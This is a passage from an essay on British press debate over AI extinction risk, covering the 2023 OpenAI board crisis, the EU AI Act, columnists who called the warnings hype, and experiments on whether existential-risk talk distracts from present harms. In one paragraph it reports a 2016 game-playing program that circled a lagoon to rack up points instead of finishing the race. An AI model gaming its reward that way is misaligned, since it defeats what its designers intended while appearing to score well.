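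OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, an arrangement meant to let them put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. They had the formal power to dismiss him, but Microsoft offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Within five days he was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

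The board's announcement had mentioned candour and not safety, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the reason. Many people nevertheless saw the crisis as a fight between those who feared AI and those who wanted to build it faster. A Le Monde headline in Horváthová's bibliography reads "AI doomers have lost a battle", and Kenan Malik wrote an Observer column about the affair. The crisis is better evidence about power than about motives, because the board had full legal authority but could not use it against the staff and the largest investor together. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors, and Altman was still chief executive in late 2026.

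The European Union came closest to controlling AI by law. On 8 December negotiators for its parliament and member governments reached a political agreement on the AI Act. The European Commission had originally proposed rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. After ChatGPT, legislators added duties for the companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that might pose "systemic risk". They initially set the threshold for the stricter duties at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) in training, which only a handful of models had crossed. France, Germany and Italy had argued in November for leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct, so the companies came fairly close to avoiding binding rules in Europe as well.

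Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 and it came into force that August. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies for breaking them.

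## The writers who called the warnings hype

Several writers in the Guardian and the Observer thought the fear of extinction was exaggerated and that it suited the AI companies, whose products they said were already doing harm. They doubted that public debate could easily deal with both kinds of danger, though European legislators wrote rules for hiring software and for the largest AI models into the same law.

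### Doom as advertising

The Guardian published "The apocalypse isn't coming. We must resist cynicism and fear about AI" by the novelist and essayist Stephen Marche on 15 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement. It is one of the five articles that Horváthová read closely for her master's dissertation, and she reports that Marche called talk of extinction "silly" and "a distraction". He began with earlier hype, such as claims that WeWork would transform commercial property and cryptocurrency would transform banking. He then argued that predictions of doom are a form of advertising that helps technology companies win credibility and money from investors. He likened the fear to religious belief and thought it owed more to popular culture than to science.

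Marche thought the real problems were political. He argued that misinformation and economic inequality are older than AI and come from the way societies are organised. He wanted governments to regulate particular harms, such as the effects of social media algorithms on mental health.

WeWork and cryptocurrency are weak precedents for the claim that the warnings were advertising. Their promoters exaggerated, but they promised riches and did not warn that their products might kill everyone. Marche also ended by calling AI an "alien" that even its engineers do not fully understand. Horváthová sees this as a lapse into the mystique he had been attacking. It also weakens his case, because engineers who do not fully understand a system are poorly placed to promise that it is safe.

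Horváthová's reading needs some caution too. She opposes the extinction debate and admits that she may be less able to criticise articles she agrees with, which presumably include Marche's. She also twice names Nick Bostrom as founder of the Future of Life Institute, but he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate body at Oxford. The mistake does not affect her account of Marche, but it weakens her wider argument about who was behind the warnings. Marche's was the only one of her five articles in which she found a real willingness to question the motives of the people issuing the warnings.

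John Naughton, a weekly columnist for the Observer since 1987, was a quieter sceptic. In his column on 2 April, the day Stuart Russell's article defending the pause letter appeared, he recalled Steve Jobs's description of the computer as "a bicycle of the mind", a tool that amplifies human abilities. In the extract in his blog post *Thursday 6 April, 2023*, Naughton (2023) called software like ChatGPT "a mighty powerful bicycle" and complained that the industry had made machine learning respectable by renaming it AI.

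Naughton's column of 28 May was headlined "AI will be everywhere, but its rise will be mundane not apocalyptic". In *Wednesday 31 May, 2023*, Naughton (2023) reproduces a passage about OpenAI's decision to let other companies build ChatGPT into their own products for a fee. He expected ChatGPT to spread much as Google Maps had. This is a good account of how software spreads, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since a technology used in every office and power station can do more damage when it fails. His November headline "Taylorism 2.1 is coming to the workplace", which he noted in *Wednesday 22 November, 2023* (Naughton, 2023), refers to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers to make them more productive.

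Naughton (2023) also endorsed a harsher version of the advertising argument in a blog post, *Monday 26 June, 2023*, which recommended an essay by Scott Galloway, an American business professor, and added "Spot on". Galloway argued that established companies spread fear so that governments would license AI and shut out new competitors. He also thought announcing the end of the world was an excellent way for a "semifamous computer engineer" to become more famous.

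Yet Naughton greatly admired Geoffrey Hinton, whom he wrote about in the Observer after Hinton left Google. In *Friday 11 October, 2024*, Naughton (2024) called him "the exact opposite of a noxious, bumptious tech bro". Hinton gave much the same warning as the executives, so a reader who shares Naughton's opinions of both has to judge the warning separately from the people who repeat it.

### The people behind the machine

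Kenan Malik, another Observer columnist, made the fullest case against the warnings. His column of 11 June was headlined "Fantasy fears about AI are obscuring how we already abuse machine intelligence". The version on his own website, *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023), began with Randal Quran Reid, a young black man whom police in Georgia had arrested the previous November. Louisiana police wanted him for two thefts in New Orleans, but he had never been to Louisiana. Their only evidence was a mistaken facial recognition match, which the warrants described as "a credible source". Reid spent six days in jail while his family paid thousands of dollars for lawyers.

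Malik blamed people more than software. Programmers built the system, a police force chose to use it, and officers believed the match and ignored Reid's protests. Malik called the habit of blaming machines for human decisions "moral outsourcing", a term he borrowed from Rumman Chowdhury, a social scientist and technology developer. He saw the same habit in talk of AI "eliminating jobs", because employers and governments decide whether to replace workers.

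Reid's case supports this well, since at nearly every stage somebody could have prevented the arrest by checking. Malik is less convincing when he uses the idea against the spring warnings, because people can fear a machine that nobody can control and also hold its builders responsible for making it. The pause letter's signatories blamed people too, complaining about "unelected tech leaders".

Malik also asked why executives who believed their products were so dangerous kept spending billions on them. He compared them to an addict who begs for enforced rehab. The comparison does little to undermine their warnings, because an addict who begs for rehab is usually right that the drug is dangerous. Executives may also keep spending because they expect a competitor to build the same system and think dropping out would achieve nothing. That reasoning may be self-serving, but it is consistent with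 real fear.

### What the machines could do

Much of Malik's confidence rested on his low opinion of the technology. He wrote in June that ChatGPT was good at "cutting and pasting text" and had "negligible understanding of the real world". His column of 26 November, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (Malik, 2023), quoted Grady Booch, an IBM software scientist, who thought that AGI would not arrive even "in the lifetime of your children's children". Malik called the possibility of machines exercising power over people "speculation unwarranted by current developments".

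Malik (2022) had explained his reasons in *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, a week or so after ChatGPT's release. He listed some of the chatbot's errors, including the claims that nine women could produce a baby in one month and that crushed glass was a useful health supplement. He expected later versions to make fewer mistakes, but thought a deeper problem would remain because a computer manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean. He argued that people learn meaning by living in a community, which a computer doesn't do.

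That is a philosophical claim, and better performance can't refute it directly. It also has less bearing on the danger than Malik supposed, because a system that finds flaws in a bank's software can do harm whether or not it understands what a bank is.

Later results contradicted his claim about capability. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had tried AlphaEvolve, a system that uses large language models to write and improve programs, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. The better answers were new, so the system could not have cut and pasted them. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

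AI still can't match people at some intellectual tasks, and Malik was right that AGI was not about to appear in 2023. But Booch's forecast that AGI was several generations away now looks very hard to defend.

This removes Malik's main reason for calling the fear of extinction a fantasy, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. Many specialists also take large-scale harm seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose average estimate of the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, compared with 12.8% for harm from false information. Catastrophic harm is a broader category than extinction, and the experts could be wrong as a group.

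Malik's other arguments do not depend on AI being weak. Police officers should check the software's matches, however good it becomes, and disputes over who controls AI grow more important as it becomes more powerful.

### Whose values

In the November column, Malik asked which "human values" AI was supposed to be aligned with, and who would choose them. People disagree about how far to restrict speech to prevent hatred or online harm, and he pointed to the arguments over Britain's Online Safety Act. A promise to align AI with "human values" would not settle that disagreement. Attempts to control disinformation also often give technology companies more power to police the public.

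This is a serious objection to any company that offers to settle such disputes through engineering. It has less force against the fear of extinction, because people who disagree about free speech can still agree that they don't want to die. Alignment can also fail where nobody disagrees about values. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race, but the program learned to circle a lagoon and score well by hitting the same targets repeatedly.

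Malik's next argument was cleverer but weaker. He argued that algorithms discriminate against minorities "precisely because they are aligned to human values". The algorithms learn from records of a society full of discrimination and reproduce that discrimination in criminal justice, healthcare and recruitment.

The argument confuses copying patterns in data with following intentions. Suppose a company wants software to pick the best applicants and trains it on twenty years of hiring decisions. If past managers preferred men, the program may learn to prefer men too. It would then be copying what the managers did and failing to do what the company wanted, which is misalignment in the usual sense. The managers' decisions are also a poor guide to their values, since some may have sincerely opposed discrimination and practised it anyway.

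Malik could reply that some employers want the discrimination, or do not care about it as long as the software is cheap. The program would then be doing what its owner wanted while harming the applicants. That is a better argument than the one he made, and it leads to his main concern, power.

### Who holds power

The headline of Malik's November column urged readers to worry less about AI than about "the people who control it". The column was prompted by the crisis at OpenAI, which Malik thought fear of AI had probably caused, though the board had given a different reason. He argued that a few people already exercise power "to the detriment of the majority" and that technology helps them strengthen that power. In his view, it suits them to describe social problems as technical ones that lie in the future.

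Malik (2024) returned to the subject the following spring with better evidence. *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* discussed emails that OpenAI had published after Elon Musk sued it. In one, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Musk that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI developed. Musk answered "Yup". When the company later kept secret how ChatGPT worked, Sutskever said that openness would help people who wanted to do harm. Malik called this sort of reasoning the "Egbert manoeuvre", after a king in an H. G. Wells novel who helps impose a world government without asking the governed. Those who use it insist that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control and must stay in the hands of a select few.

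The emails show that OpenAI's founders planned early on to be less open than the company's name suggested. Their safety reason could still have been true, because secrecy can protect both the public and a company's profits. Some people who warned of catastrophe also wanted more scrutiny. The pause letter's signatories asked for independent audits and new regulators, which would have given outsiders more power over OpenAI.

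Malik's fear of concentrated power is compatible with the fear of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, someone who cares only about humanity's survival still has a reason to care about present harms.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

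Marche and Malik both used the distraction argument. So did the editors of the science journal Nature, who in June 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies to critics of this kind, arguing that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. A House of Lords committee later took a middle position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, its members thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

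*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into two causal claims. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the second is that these draw effort away from present harms. Either claim could be false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the fear and the investment, rather than the fear causing the investment.

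Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simpler claim that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were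 within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating rose slightly, by 0.18. Across the groups in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

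In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. But only the second experiment included British participants, and the main results combine the two countries, so the evidence about the Guardian's home readers is thinner than 10,800 British participants would have provided.

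*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that people care more about nearer dangers. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, whereas concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want to find messages that work. If they are right, Malik overestimated how much most people worried about extinction.

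Some readers have overstated Hoes and Gilardi's result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Gilardi drew a milder conclusion in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where he told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

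Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news. The researchers also asked participants directly about immediate harms, rather than seeing whether they would think of them unprompted. More importantly, although a person can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

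Evidence about newsrooms and governments is patchier and mixed. Figures from Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that coverage of specific abuses and of broad threats grew together after ChatGPT's release, though coverage of present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The British government did turn its AI taskforce towards safety, but ministers had never meant its money for people like Reid, a victim of biased software.
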